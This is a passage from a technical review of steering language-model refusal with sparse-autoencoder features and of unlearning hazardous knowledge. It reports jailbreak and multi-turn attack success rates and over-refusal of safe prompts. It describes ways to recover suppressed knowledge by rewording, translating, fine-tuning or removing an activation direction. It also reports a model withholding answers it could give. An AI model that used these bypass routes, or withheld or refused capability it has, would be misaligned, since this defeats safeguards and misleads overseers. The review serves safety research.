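O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. To find refusal features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, as one typical unsafe request, and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal.

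They then clamped each of the 52 features in turn to a value of 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts. Many of the unsafe ones are framed as role play or hypothetical scenarios. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, so the group used it for their main tests, clamping it at 10 and 12. All figures are percentages.

| Test | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Clamp at 12, flagged prompts only |
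|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.33 | 90.65 | 96.02 | 85.90 |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.03 | 40.63 | 68.36 | 9.10 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.60 | 36.40 | 45.60 | 22.00 |
| MMLU | 68.80 | 58.62 | 35.98 | 66.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.00 | 60.11 | 53.82 | 65.65 |
| GSM8K | 82.50 | 69.98 | 35.56 | 84.69 |

XSTest contains safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program).

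At a clamp of 10, refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe ones by 35. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were unsafe, the clamp would refuse about 3 more unsafe prompts and about 343 more safe ones. Some of Wild Guard's safe prompts resemble jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals of safe prompts than this, but the number would have to be far lower for the clamp to do more good than harm.

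Another of the 52 features, number 20528, gave a better trade-off. Clamping it to 12 made the model refuse 79.10 per cent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts and only 19.47 per cent of safe ones. The GSM8K score fell to 76.88 per cent, a much smaller loss than with the first feature, though MMLU still dropped to 57.51 per cent. Clamping both features to 12 made the model refuse 90 per cent of safe prompts and cut its MMLU score to 26 per cent, about what random guessing would get.

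### Why accuracy fell

The steered model scored lower because it got more answers wrong. O'Brien's group looked for refusals in all three accuracy tests and found none. At a clamp of 12, the model chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other, and accuracy fell in every category, including mathematics. In high-school world history it fell from 81 to 27 per cent. The model answered 270 instead of 30 when a school mathematics problem asked how many flats were empty in a building of 120 with three-quarters occupied.

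When the group ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions without steering, MMLU scores fell by only about two points and GSM8K scores rose by three, so the SAE itself did not cause the decline seen with steering.

In the first version of their paper, they also tested whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal. When they raised feature 216, which makes the model bring up Western philosophy, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature. The model discussed Kant when asked how to cancel a mobile phone subscription, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of accuracy is therefore probably a side effect of this kind of steering in general, rather than a result of making the model more cautious.

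The philosophy feature also exposed a weakness in using refusal counts to measure safety. In the 250-prompt sample, clamping it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts from about 58 to 34 per cent, but that drop may overstate the loss of safety. When a user asked how to sabotage a neighbour's brakes, the steered model discussed sabotage as a philosophical idea, which isn't a refusal but wouldn't help anyone damage a car.

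The group also tried multiplying the feature's activity instead of clamping it, which should leave unrelated text unaffected. Multiplying by 100 barely affected accuracy, but it raised refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 21.6 to 32.8 per cent without increasing refusals of the unsafe ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU accuracy to 1.8 per cent. The feature must therefore be faintly active on ordinary exam questions too, and multiplication amplifies that activity.

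Llama 3.1 8B offered a better tradeoff between safety and capability, but only over a narrow range of clamp values. Clamping its feature 28305 to 2 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts from 59.81 to 76.53 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 3.07 to 8.47 per cent, while MMLU scores fell by less than five points and GSM8K scores by about two. At a clamp of 3, the GSM8K score fell to 7.05 per cent, while refusals of unsafe prompts rose only to 82.23 per cent. A developer would have to find the right strength for each feature and keep it well below the level at which the model's performance collapses.

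### Attacks that build up over a conversation

Unsafe requests often don't arrive in a single message. To simulate this, O'Brien's group had GPT-4o play an attacker who talks to the model for up to ten turns, starting with innocent questions on a subject and moving gradually towards a harmful request. If the model refuses, the attacker backs up and tries another way. The attack succeeds if any one reply does what the attacker wanted. The group ran roughly 100 conversations for each of five goals, with these success rates in per cent:

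| Attacker's goal | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a Molotov cocktail | 87.63 | 76.15 | 45.45 |
| Misinformation about vaccines | 21.88 | 17.76 | 17.17 |
| Text blaming the gender pay gap on women's choices | 23.66 | 27.52 | 17.35 |
| Instructions for malware | 79.78 | 41.35 | 40.40 |
| A racist manifesto | 66.67 | 50.94 | 42.55 |
| Average | 55.92 | 42.74 | 32.58 |

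On the pay gap, the model did worse with the weaker clamp than with none. With so few conversations, the four-point difference could easily be chance (its standard error is about six), so this clamp probably did little on this topic. The Molotov result is more troubling because the group had found the feature in a refusal of exactly this request, yet the attacker still got instructions in nearly half of these conversations, even at the strength that ruined the model's mathematics.

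Steering worked much better against strings of nonsense text found by automated search, like the one Li's group used on Yi-34B. When O'Brien's group clamped two refusal features to only 4, the success rate of such strings fell from 53.75 to 13.00 per cent. The model's MMLU score fell by three points and its GSM8K score rose by two. The strings probably became less effective because they work by suppressing refusal, which a clamp prevents. But the search had been run against the unsteered model, and an attacker who could run it against the steered one might do better.

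Low clamps did little to stop an attacker that used a language model to keep rewriting a request in plausible English. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.44 per cent of the time without steering, 82.04 per cent at a clamp of 6, and 10.01 per cent at a clamp of 12, where the model's accuracy is unacceptable.

### A written instruction and a gate

The simplest alternative to steering is a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before every conversation. O'Brien's group used one to tell Phi-3 Mini to behave responsibly and to stop responding to users who kept rephrasing a refused request. In the revised version of their paper, the system prompt barely reduced accuracy, and the gradual attacks succeeded in 29.36 per cent of conversations on average, slightly less often than with the strongest clamp.

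An appendix gives a different figure for the model with a system prompt, 71.2 per cent, with the attacker succeeding every time on two of the five goals. The group see the differences between their baselines as a sign of how hard it is to rely on a language model as judge. The two figures differ by 42 points, much more than the 23-point improvement from steering, so the multi-turn results can't show which method is better. The comparison is clearer on single prompts, where the model refused 69.5 per cent of unsafe Wild Guard prompts with the system prompt and 90.65 per cent with a clamp of 10. However, the clamp also reduces accuracy and makes the model refuse more safe prompts.

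O'Brien and colleagues removed most of those drawbacks by using a separate seven-billion-parameter model to classify each prompt, and steering only when it classified the prompt as unsafe. Accuracy returned almost to normal, and refusals of safe prompts rose by only three points (last column of the first table). The makers of Wild Guard had trained the classifier for this kind of prompt, so it would probably make more mistakes on real users' questions. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers.

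As with the gated clamps on biology, a fixed refusal would stop at least as many unsafe prompts as steering. One possible advantage of steering is that the model can still answer some safe prompts that the classifier flags by mistake. This fits the group's suggestion to steer on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain.

### Zeroing religion and politics in Gemma 2 9B

Patil, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Neurosurgeon*, suppressed topics instead, to try to stop the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from giving opinions on religion and politics. They had a language model write pairs of sentences, one with the topic and one without, and used the pairs to find features that were active mainly when the topic was present. They set these features to zero while Gemma ran. Gemini 2.0 graded whether the replies avoided the topic and whether they were coherent.

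Steering scored higher than written instructions on both measures when prompts were meant to draw out sensitive opinions. The group saw no loss of quality on neutral questions about mathematics, science and history.

This is surprising, because Farrell and colleagues found zero ablation ineffective on biology questions. Nobody has tested the reason for the difference, but the tasks differ in ways that would favour Patil's group. A model can avoid giving an opinion just by leaving it out. For example, it can describe several views of abortion law without endorsing one, and it loses no knowledge. On a multiple-choice question, the model fails only if it ranks a wrong option above the right one, and a weakened biology signal may still be enough to prevent that.

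Small effects can also add up over a long reply in a way they can't in a single multiple-choice answer. Suppose that each sentence has a 30 per cent chance of containing an opinion, and that zeroing a feature cuts this to 10 per cent. If the sentences were independent, the share of five-sentence replies without any opinion would rise from 17 to 59 per cent.

The model's earlier training may also have helped. Chat models often learn to stay neutral on politics, so zeroing features may only have had to strengthen an existing habit. Patil's group also tried different layers and numbers of features and reported the best combination, which came from layer 9.

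Giving the steered model multiple-choice questions about religion could help separate these explanations. If it still answered correctly, that would mean zeroing had changed what the model brings up unprompted without removing its knowledge of religion. That would be enough for a company that doesn't want its chatbot to take political sides, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants facts about a pathogen, because they can keep asking until the model supplies them.

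### Choosing features by comparing harmful and harmless text

O'Brien's group found their features in a single refusal. Two later studies used larger comparisons to look for features with fewer side effects.

Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, worked with layer 25 of Llama-3 8B and an SAE with 65,536 features. They ran 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model and scored each feature by

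$$\text{score}_f = \frac{|d_f|}{\max_j |d_j|} + 0.5\,(1 - v_f),$$

where $d_f$ is the normalised difference in the feature's activity between harmful and harmless prompts, and $v_f$ is its variance, scaled from 0 to 1. The first term favours features with a large difference, and the second favours consistent ones. They turned down features that were more active on harmful prompts and turned up those that were more active on harmless ones, by up to four times the feature's maximum activity.

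Bhargav and Zhu report that safety improved by 18.9 per cent and utility by 11.1 per cent, and conclude that well-chosen features can overcome the usual trade-off between the two. They measured safety with AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government and company policies, and utility with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the model's replies with those of a reference model. Neither benchmark measures factual knowledge or mathematics, where Phi-3 Mini lost most, so the study doesn't contradict O'Brien's results. Bhargav and Zhu's procedure also picks the feature and strength with the best safety and utility scores, which tends to overstate how well that combination works.

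The description of the method also contains an error. It gives 1.7 as the score a feature had to exceed to go forward, but the formula can't produce more than 1.5, and the best feature scored 1.0.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, ignores how strongly features are active and counts only how often. If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_A$ of samples from harmful responses and $p_B$ of samples from harmless ones, the information it gives about which set a sample came from is

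$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_A+p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_A)+H(p_B)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

A feature that is always active in one set and never in the other gives 1 bit. A feature active on 20 per cent of one set and none of the other gives 0.108 bits, while one active on 60 per cent of one set and 40 per cent of the other gives only 0.029 bits, although the difference is 20 percentage points in both cases.

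The method estimates how a small push along each feature's direction would change the activity of all the others. It then picks the features that together move the whole pattern of activity fastest from harmful responses towards harmless ones, rather than simply picking the most informative features.

Morise tested ten such features on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 5. Steering raised the average score for harmlessness from 4.47 to 4.86, for ethics from 4.38 to 4.85, and for fluency from 4.76 to 4.99. The gains were small in absolute terms because the unsteered model already scored close to the maximum, but steering closed about three-quarters of the remaining gap in harmlessness. Fluency may have risen only because short refusals are easy to write well. The safety test included no harmless prompts or general knowledge questions, so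 it can't show whether the steered model refused too much or lost accuracy.

Only four of the ten features were obviously related to danger or refusal. The other six were active on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which set the tone or limit the scope of a reply. A developer choosing features by their labels would probably have skipped most of these six.

### Lowering a topic or raising refusal

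Amplifying a single refusal feature can reduce help with more than one dangerous subject. For example, a feature found in a refusal about Molotov cocktails also reduced help with malware. But the knowledge stays fully available to the model, and a feature that isn't tied to a topic can cause refusals on any subject. Suppressing a topic feature limits the intervention to that subject, at least in principle, but doesn't lead the model to explain that it won't help.

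Topic steering and refusal can also work against each other. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes experiments on gemma-2-2b-it with prompts close to the border between compliance and refusal. The model originally complied with one about a laboratory experiment. When the researchers added an "infectious disease" feature, it refused, and its refusal matched the subject of the feature. If a model relies on such features to recognise a dangerous request, suppressing them could make it more willing to answer. Clamping biology features in a safety-trained chat model could therefore lower its WMDP-Bio score but also weaken its refusals. Tests that only compare the probabilities of the four answer letters would miss the weaker refusals.

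*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined both strategies. For each harmful prompt, the method lets the unsteered model begin its answer and identifies which features support that beginning. It then runs the model again with those features set to zero, and raises a fixed set of refusal features for the first part of the reply. The group tested it on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had no chat training, using 900 harmful requests hidden inside plausible tasks, such as managing the crowdfunding for a film. Collapsed replies are degenerate text, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and all figures are percentages.

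| Method | Harmful replies | Refusals | Other safe replies | Collapsed replies | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| O'Brien's method | 65.0 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| REINS | 26.3 | 63.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7 | 62.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 49.9 |

Neither half of REINS was enough on its own. Zeroing features reduced harmful replies, but many of the replacements were safe text without a clear refusal. Raising refusal produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. Zeroing therefore changed what the model wrote, as it did in Patil's experiment, though Ding and colleagues chose the features separately for each prompt and could use SAEs at every layer.

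O'Brien's method produced no extra refusals here, and almost a fifth of the replies collapsed. The model may be part of the reason. Raising a refusal feature can only strengthen a behavior the model already has, and Phi-3 Mini had learned to refuse before steering, while Qwen3.5-4B-Base had not.

The gated version restored general knowledge and kept nearly all of the safety gain, so the gate must have caught about 98 or 99 per cent of the harmful prompts. A system that gave a fixed refusal to every prompt the gate caught would have refused nearly all of the harmful ones. The steered model refused 62.7 per cent and still gave harmful replies to more than a quarter.

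## Tests with reworded questions and attempts to recover the knowledge

A clamp that suppresses an answer on a benchmark can fail in two ways when someone rewords the question. In a miss, the features that trigger the clamp aren't active on the new wording, so the model answers as usual. In a bypass, they are active and the clamp takes effect, but the knowledge still reaches the answer through other features, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture, or later layers.

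If the features are active on a share $d$ of rewordings, and the clamp blocks the answer to a share $b$ of those, then the share of rewordings that still get an answer is

$$1 - d\,b .$$

If both rates are 95 per cent, about 10 per cent of rewordings get through. Someone who tried ten rewordings would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. Rewordings of the same question probably succeed or fail together to some extent, which would lower that figure.

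The two failures need different remedies. A developer can reduce misses by monitoring more features or lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. Reducing bypasses requires stronger clamps or clamps at more layers, which may do more damage to the model's other abilities. To find out which failure a model has, researchers would need to record whether the features were active on each reworded question, as well as whether the answer was right. The direct tests of feature steering mostly report only the answers.

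### Reordering the answer options

The mildest change to a question is to reorder its answer options. When Farrell and colleagues clamped the natural-selection feature in gemma-2b-it in 2024, the model got question 841 wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orderings. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Where it was 2, the model still answered correctly in 22 orderings, but a test using only one of the other two would have counted the question as suppressed.

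By the group's standard, a perfectly unlearned model should be right in at most 6 orderings, the average for guessing. The model meets this standard on question 841, where it is right in 5. The standard is slightly strict, since a model that guessed afresh for each ordering would be right in more than 6 about 39 per cent of the time, but guessing could not explain 22 correct answers.

Question 841 may have met the standard only because the clamp changed the model's preference among the letters. In the original order, the clamp moved the model's choice from A to C. If the clamp only made the model prefer the letter C, the model would answer correctly in the 6 orderings that put the correct option at C, which is close to the 5 observed.

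Reordering the answer options could also cause misses. A language model processes text from left to right, so the text before the correct option changes with the ordering, and the feature may be more active on that option in some orderings than in others.

### An adversarial search on one question

In 2025, Khoriaty and colleagues ran an automated search for extra text that would make gemma-2-2b give a target answer to one WMDP-Bio question. The search could get the unmodified model to produce output about *E. coli* and viral RNA, but the output of the Refusal Clamp and RMU models remained gibberish.

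This is very weak evidence of how well the clamp resists attack. The test used one question and no attack succeeded, so the true success rate could be anywhere up to 95 per cent at the usual level of confidence. The search also failed against RMU, although other researchers had already broken established unlearning methods with enough computing power. Khoriaty's group conclude that they used too little computing power or the wrong techniques, and they call for longer searches on more questions.

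O'Brien's group ran much larger adversarial tests, described earlier, but they raised a refusal feature instead of lowering a topic.

### Relearning through fine-tuning

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore suppressed knowledge in gemma-2-2b-it by fine-tuning it through a company's servers. They trained the model on the WMDP-Bio questions themselves for ten epochs (passes through the data) and measured its accuracy along the way. In different runs, they turned on their gated clamp only during fine-tuning, only afterwards when the model answered questions, or both times.

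| Model | Clamp on | WMDP-Bio accuracy over ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | never | dips, then rises |
| RMU | never | rises quickly and ends above the fine-tuned original |
| Original | when answering | rises slowly |
| Original | during fine-tuning | near guessing for about six epochs, then recovers |
| Original | both | near guessing through epoch 7 |
| RMU | when answering | near guessing throughout |

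The clamp resisted relearning much better than RMU did, and combining the two worked best. But clamping during fine-tuning caused a moderate loss of accuracy on MMLU in the later epochs. Fine-tuning stopped after ten epochs, so where accuracy was still rising, we don't know how high it would have gone.

The slow rise when the clamp was on only during answering suggests that the model got around the clamp. Muhamed's group found that fine-tuning barely changed the direction or size of the model's activations, so the features were probably still active on the questions. If so, the fine-tuned model could answer despite the clamp.

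A more serious limitation is that the group fine-tuned on the test questions. A model that had never known the answers could also learn them this way, so the experiment cannot separate recovered knowledge from newly memorised answers. An attacker who already had the questions and answers would also gain little from the model.

Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 that avoids this problem, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the suppressed facts, then asked about others that the models could not infer from the first set. Accuracy returned to as much as 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same test on a clamped model would show whether a customer could recover facts they did not already have.

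### Do features still fire on reworded text?

There seems to be no published measurement of how often hazardous-biology features stay active when someone paraphrases or translates a question, but two studies from 2026 looked at how rewording affects SAE features in general.

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features and set all others to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples of features that were barely strong enough to be kept on a sentence, then were set to zero on a paraphrase after a small change in strength. One feature ranked 128th, the last place that counted as active, on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and 155th on a paraphrase. Another fell from 128th to 134th when a sentence about ad blockers was paraphrased.

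These examples are borderline, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. A strongly active feature would be much less likely to drop out. Muhamed's group also used a different type of SAE, which compares each feature with its own threshold. In that design, competition from other features can't switch a feature off, but a feature just above its threshold could still fall below it.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features active on 1,000 prompts before and after several kinds of change. Adding context to a prompt or wrapping it in other text changed the set of active features more than either of two kinds of small local edit did. This suggests that testing a clamp only on close paraphrases could underestimate how often it misses, since real users often surround a question with background or a story.

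A gate that checks the whole prompt can still work when its features miss some individual words. In the earlier invented example, the gate fired if more than 12 per cent of tokens activated a selected feature, and a 30-token question had nine such tokens. A rewording of the same length would have to remove six of the nine to avoid triggering the gate. Farrell's clamp acts on each token separately, so missing one important word could be enough for it to fail. But the gate is more vulnerable to long prompts, as that example also showed.

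### A detector that fails in Russian

The best available evidence on translation comes from detectors that don't use SAEs. In May 2026, Pan and Wang tested two of them on questions about the invented authors in TOFU. One was a linear classifier that they trained on a language model's embeddings of labelled English questions. The other was their own cluster-based system, described earlier, which uses a multilingual embedding model. The table gives the percentage of questions about blocked authors that each detector refused, for the smallest and largest sets of blocked questions.

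| Wording | Classifier, 40 questions | Classifier, 400 questions | Pan and Wang's system, 40 questions | Pan and Wang's system, 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Paraphrased English | 95.0 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| French | 80.0 | 49.2 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Portuguese | 32.5 | 11.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Russian | 20.0 | 11.3 | 100 | 94.5 |

The classifier performed well on paraphrases but missed at least four-fifths of the Russian questions, despite a perfect score on the original wording. Pan and Wang attribute that score partly to overfitting. Their own system worked in every language shown, though it refused more harmless questions in Russian than in English (4.9 per cent compared with 0.6 per cent, with the largest set). It also refused at least 94 per cent of dangerous questions wrapped in two common kinds of jailbreak.

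Like the classifier, an SAE gate depends on a language model's internal representation of the prompt. Muhamed's group also chose their features and set their threshold on English text, and they read the features at layer 3, where the model may still represent the words of a particular language more than their meaning. But an SAE learns its features from a huge range of text rather than a few hundred questions, so those features may carry over to other languages better than the classifier did. Researchers could test this without steering by translating the WMDP-Bio questions and counting how many still trigger the gate.

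### Indirect and reversed questions

The rest of the evidence on rewording comes from methods that change the model's weights. RMU is the most relevant of these because it appears to work much like clamping a feature.

In July 2026, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. They asked for each fact in three ways:

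- A direct question names the topic, for example by asking how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- An indirect question asks for the same fact without the name, for example by referring to the disaster of January 1986.
- A reversed question supplies the fact and asks for the topic, for example by asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

The table shows the percentage of facts the model still knew. For the first three columns of figures, the researchers trained each method on an older set of questions. For the last three, they used a new set that included reversed questions and more carefully chosen facts for the model to keep, but no indirect questions.

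| Method | Old set: direct | Old set: direct or indirect | Old set: reversed | New set: direct | New set: direct or indirect | New set: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 68 | 96 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RMU looked almost perfect when tested only with direct questions, but the model still revealed most of the facts when the questions were reworded. The scoring is strict, because a fact counts as known if any of 15 variants of a question reveals it. If each variant independently had a 5 per cent chance of revealing a fact, 54 per cent of facts would count as known. But the other methods were scored the same way, and JensUn++, the researchers' own method, passed almost completely. Fragile suppression is therefore a weakness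 of particular methods and training data, not of all unlearning.

RMU was also the only method that the better data didn't help, possibly because it had learned to react to the name "Challenger", which is missing from the indirect and reversed questions. A clamp that relies on a few features could have the same weakness if a user described a pathogen without naming it. But RMU's 80 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for hazardous biology, because avoiding the name of a single event is much easier than asking a useful question about virology without any words that activate virology features.

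Some questions make a model work out the suppressed fact as an intermediate step. In an example from Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the model has to name the continent where a man held citizenship, but the question doesn't mention his country. The group tested six unlearning methods on three models with up to 32 billion parameters, using direct questions and six types of multi-step question. They measured forgetting as

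$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}},$$

so 100 per cent means that the model got everything wrong, and a negative figure means that it improved.

Forgetting on direct questions poorly predicted forgetting on other kinds of question. On Qwen3-14B, PALU scored 80.4 per cent for forgetting on direct questions, but −0.9 per cent on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not hold. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 22.0 per cent on direct questions and 6.8 per cent on questions that applied a general rule to a case, but 87.9 per cent on questions that combined two conditions. The high scores may partly reflect damage to the model's reasoning, since a model can fail a multi-step question while retaining every fact in it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) similarly found that models could infer an apparently erased encyclopedic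 fact from related facts, even when they assigned low confidence to those.

A clamp at an early layer may be especially likely to fail on multi-step questions. If the suppressed fact isn't in the prompt and the model works it out only in later layers, a feature at layer 3 can't detect it. Clamps at several layers could catch it later, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Persistent questioning

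In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, tested four weight-training methods on Llama-3.2-3B by having another language model question it and keep revising the questions. They used 40 questions about two invented authors and eight general styles of questioning. Microsoft Research presented the results to a wider audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026).

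| Method | Attacks that recovered the answer, all styles (%) | Plain rewording (%) | Multiple-choice style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 87.5 | – | – |
| RMU | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| AltPO | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| SimNPO | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| NPO | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |

RMU reduced recovery by only about 3 points compared with no unlearning. For every method, recovery was lowest when the attacker asked the question as multiple choice. Most of the evidence on clamping hazardous-biology features comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may overstate how well suppression would work in conversation.

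The absolute success rates are probably overestimates. A judge model counted an attack as successful if its score for the answer passed a fairly low threshold, and a human who checked ten answers agreed with it on only seven. In two of the other three, the judge had accepted a plausible but wrong answer. In the published example of a successful attack, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could easily guess from the name. A comparison with a model that had never learned about the authors would show how many successes were guesses.

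Translated questions, without any adversarial wording, recovered answers in only 2.95 per cent of cases. Gupta's group tested whether the model's answer shared enough words with the reference answer, while Pan and Wang, whose results seem to conflict with this one, tested whether a detector recognised a question. A correct answer in Hindi would share almost no words with an English reference, which could explain the low rate. The rates for individual languages fit this explanation fairly well, at 10 per cent in German and zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. Low leakage on this measure is therefore weak evidence that suppression works across languages.

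Feature steering also needs to be tested with an attacker that keeps trying. The rates for these four methods don't carry over to it, because they depend on how each method changed the weights. Even among the four, the questions that leaked most were largely different from model to model.

### Hidden knowledge

Shone and Dunlap examined how unlearning methods lower scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). Both were at Anthropic, Shone through its Fellows programme. They studied neurons in publicly released models. A neuron is an individual unit inside a layer that adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

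Part of the evidence comes from comparing the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of those models scored close to chance when asked for a letter. This shows that a model can recognise the right answer among four, which is easier than producing it unprompted.

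新智元 describes two ways in which the methods hid knowledge. Some acted like a switch, with cybersecurity text triggering a disruption in the model's calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test worked this way. Others, including NPO, let the model compute the answer and then blocked it near the output by making neurons that are active on all text at least 3 times stronger, and sometimes more than 50 times. In some of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons returned suppressed answers to first place.

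Shone and Dunlap could also undo much of the suppression without changing any neurons. Under two suppression methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's activations in a common direction. When they removed that shift, the model ranked the right answer first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. According to Farrell and colleagues, Arditi and Chughtai reported a similar result in 2024, when removing a single direction from the activations of an RMU model restored a significant fraction of its knowledge.

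This finding applies to feature steering almost by definition, since a gated clamp is the same kind of switch, built deliberately by a developer. The clamp leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the knowledge clearly remains. But the finding changes the comparison with other methods, because many that retrain the weights don't remove the knowledge either, which makes its presence in a clamped model less of a disadvantage. The recovery techniques matter less for a clamp in practice, because they require control over the model's internals. A customer using the model on a company's servers doesn't have that control, and someone with the weights can simply leave the clamp out.

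The network's structure also gives some reason to expect bypasses. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several paths, and that researchers usually have to change many neurons before the model gets the fact wrong. Clamping a few features at one layer may leave some of those paths intact, although a very large clamp can disrupt everything after it.

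An experiment with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, also showed that a model can score badly on questions it is able to answer. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. They then turned down a single refusal feature, and accuracy returned to 93 per cent. The model had been withholding answers it could still give, which standard multiple-choice scoring could not distinguish from ignorance.

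The usual benchmarks also don't test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that WMDP and TOFU use fixed questions, and that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against someone who knows the method and has access to the model's internals. Such an attacker could try to avoid triggering a clamp by looking for wordings that leave the monitored features inactive. The closest published test of this for clamps on hazardous biology appears to be Khoriaty's search on a single question.

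## Measurements of what feature steering does to other abilities

Most of the experiments described so far checked for damage to other abilities with a limited set of multiple-choice questions. A smaller group of studies made that damage their main subject. None of these studies suppressed a hazardous topic, and most steered with directions computed from two sets of prompts instead of SAE features. They are therefore a better guide to which side effects clamping a feature might have than to how large those effects would be.

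### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features from the same model and dictionary of 34 million features as the Golden Gate Bridge study. Most of the 29 concern social bias or politics. The researchers steered each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and gave the model two tests of knowledge, MMLU and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), along with tests of 11 kinds of social bias.

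Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on MMLU accuracy for any of the 29 features. Accuracy fell sharply beyond that range, and results on PubMedQA were similar. If the strengths are on the same scale as in the earlier study, the clamp that made the model call itself the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside that range, at ten times the feature's maximum. The researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, which made the results noisy even at strengths near zero. They could therefore have missed small losses inside the range.

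Steering within the range still had side effects. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. Raising an anti-abortion feature increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while raising a feature about immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9 points.

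Written instructions had similar side effects. In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus (2024) tried five instructions on abortion and five on immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured the answers on both subjects. The table compares, in percentage points, the gap between the highest and lowest results with the effect of the anti-abortion feature.

| Intervention | Change on its own subject | Change on the other subject |
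|---|---|---|
| Five instructions on abortion | 70 | 35 |
| Five instructions on immigration | 51 | 22 |
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | 50 | 22 |

In all three cases, the effect on the other subject was 43 to 50 per cent of the effect on the intended one. Some overlap is expected because views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in the text that models learn from. Anthropic treat the comparison as preliminary, but it provides no evidence that steering a feature is more precise than writing a sentence of instructions, which takes far fewer resources.

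The most encouraging result came from a feature for presenting multiple perspectives. Raising it from 0 to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, and the model's accuracy on the bias test held steady.

### Why a feature's label doesn't predict its effect

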